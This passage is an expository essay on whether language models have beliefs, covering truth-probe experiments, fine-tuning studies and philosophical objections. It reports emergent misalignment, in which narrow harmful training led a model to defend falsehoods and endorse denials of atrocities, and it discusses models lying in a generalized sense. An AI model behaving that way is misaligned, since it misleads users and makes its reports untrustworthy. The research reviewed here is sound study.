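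This does make ascribing a belief partly a matter of definition. When astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" in 2006, they chose how to use the word, but Pluto failed to meet the definition because of facts about Pluto and its orbit. Likewise, a researcher can define a generalized belief as a state that carries information and guides answers across many tasks, and still be wrong that a particular network has one. But a definition that left out any connection between belief, desire and action would no longer be about anything like belief. Chalmers thinks it is plausibly part of what belief and desire are that a system tends to do what it believes will bring about what it desires.

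Generalized belief doesn't support some of the conclusions that ordinary belief does. Lying depends on belief, so showing that a model has a generalized belief can show only that it lies in a generalized sense. That may be enough for a safety team that wants to know when a model's reports are unreliable, but it wouldn't show that the model deserves blame, as a person who lied might. Chalmers accepts that whether AI systems have genuine mental states is a further question, and that parts of it are substantive.

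### Do truth directions survive a change of context?

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give evidence on how well truth directions meet the four standards. The most basic test of coherence is negation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that failures on negated statements depend more on the model than on the probe. To test this, the researchers trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tried them on the negated versions, using Llama models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Poulis and colleagues report that the study's probes generalised well across simple logical changes but less well to question-answering datasets.

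Poulis and colleagues' results on uniformity are mixed. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities, so the direction it found can't be only about arithmetic. But when the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and trained new probes, the new directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to the old ones. They tested only models with 2 billion to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

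*Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on single statements worked quite well on short conversations that ended with a lie, but less well on some other formats. Performance improved greatly when every prompt ended with the same sentence asking the model to think about truth and lies in the conversation. The added sentence makes the probe more consistent across formats, but it may also cause the model to make a judgment that it would not otherwise have made.

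Poulis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Stefan Schouten and colleagues in which adding a premise before a statement could shift the probe's score. This shift could be a sign of belief, since a believer should change her mind when she gets new evidence, but someone who only supposed the premise would also change her conclusions for a while. To distinguish belief from supposition, a researcher could end the supposition and see whether the score returns to its old value.

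Fiction is a harder case. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" is true in a cartoon, but the city doesn't exist. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) classes such sentences as neither true nor false, and compares them with sentences about invented things that the model can't have met in training. Poulis and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Zhuofan Ying and colleagues, which found that the type of truth, such as empirical, logical or fictional, limits how far a probe generalises. This counts against uniformity if we expect one direction for every kind of truth. But some separation is desirable for belief, because if a network represented fictional and real-world truths in exactly the same way, we couldn't tell from a high probe score which kind the network would rely on.

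### Role-play and further training

Sturgeon and colleagues combined a truth probe with two tests of behaviour, which makes their study the most informative about use. In one test, they made the model assert a falsehood and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the falsehood. They compared three ways of training Llama 3.3 70B further:

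- **Persona fine-tuning** used 300 questions and answers in the voice of a historical figure.
- **Open Character Training** started from a written description of the figure's outlook, and also trained the model on its own reflections in character.
- **Emergent misalignment** is the name for what happens when training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely.

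| Training | Rise in probe score | Falsehood defended | Falsehood used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The comparison is rough because the falsehoods differed. The first two rows cover falsehoods that the historical figures would have believed. In the last row, the probe score is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible, while the behaviour tests covered a wider range.

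After persona fine-tuning, the model seemed to be acting. It spoke in character but usually gave up the character's false beliefs when challenged. Pressure alone doesn't explain this, since 65% of the time it defended statements that were true both then and now. It was also more likely to defend falsehoods with higher probe scores. The rate rose from about 7% for statements one standard deviation below the average score to 27% for those one standard deviation above. This relationship is weak, and a correlation is poorer evidence than an intervention would be that the model uses what the probe detects.

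Open Character Training is harder to interpret. The model trained this way defended its falsehoods about as often as the misaligned model did, but its probe score rose less than half as much. It may have kept to its role more stubbornly without believing the falsehoods, or it may have acquired beliefs that the probe only partly detected. We can't use the four standards to decide which measure to trust when the two conflict.

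One result also raises a doubt about accuracy. After persona fine-tuning, falsehoods that the figures would have believed scored 0.43 on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Training had added only 0.05, so they already scored about 0.38 before it. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may respond to something else in false statements that sound plausible. Reading the state as "widely asserted" would also help to explain the result, since many people once asserted these falsehoods.

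Further training can also rotate the truth direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The new truth direction had a similarity of about 0.58 with the old one after emergent misalignment, and an average of 0.40 after Open Character Training. For persona fine-tuning, the paper reports 0.97 in one comparison and 0.82 in another. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on each model. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief must keep the same vehicle through such changes. They hesitate to require this stability over time while the weights are still changing, since people mostly use models whose weights are fixed.

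### Are there any propositions to believe?

In *Language Without Propositions*, Mácha (2026) raises the more basic objection that current models have no internal propositions that could be true or false. He thinks this is the main reason they state falsehoods with apparent confidence. He defines a proposition as a discrete unit that has a truth value or a probability, that engineers can find and change independently of others, and that training or design connects to a checkable fact.

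His best evidence comes from attempts to edit the facts models have learned. In one experiment he cites, correcting a model's answer about the capital of Namibia to "Windhoek" made it less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. If the network stored each fact in its own place, correcting one shouldn't affect the other.

But Mácha also says that models represent simple propositions, each spread over a vast number of vectors. The remaining dispute is whether a proposition needs a separate vehicle, and it's not clear why it should. A compressed text file may have no separate stretch of bits for each sentence, and changing one bit can garble many sentences, yet the file still holds them all. Similarly, a person who learns she was wrong about Namibia's capital may become less sure about other capitals, but we wouldn't conclude that she had no beliefs about them. Mácha's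 proposal to build models with separate vehicles is a good one, because they would be easier to correct, but that advantage is no reason to deny that today's models represent propositions.

His second argument is that models make up too much for an interpreter to see them as mostly right and consistent, as Davidson's principle of charity requires. Chalmers replies that people give many wrong answers too, and that models are consistently right on many issues. When a model's answers vary with the wording of the question, Chalmers compares this to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between" believing, in which a person neither clearly believes something nor clearly fails to. Mácha answers that a person's mistakes occur within a system of beliefs that she can justify, whereas a model produces truths and falsehoods by the same statistical process. But human memory also seems to produce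 true and false recollections by much the same process, which weakens this reply. How often a model is right matters more than how it produces its answers, and Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on suitable questions.

### Are propositions the wrong unit?

Someone could accept that networks represent propositions and still doubt that we should describe them in those terms. Much of human thought seems to consist of sensations and images. We can describe a mental picture of a picnic table with the sentence "I am imagining a picnic table", but the sentence leaves out most of the picture. Sentences may capture even less of a network's processing, and a description of its circuits would usually predict its behaviour more exactly than a description in terms of propositions.

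Chalmers accepts part of this. His generalized attitudes can have contents that aren't like sentences, such as a mouse's map of its surroundings. He also agrees that an account of the algorithm will often predict better, but he thinks it can miss general patterns and fail to explain why a system acted as it did. Suppose two networks with quite different circuits both recommend an umbrella because they represent that it is raining. An account of the circuits would describe two separate mechanisms, while an account in terms of belief makes the same testable prediction about both networks, that they will stop recommending the umbrella when they learn that the rain has stopped.
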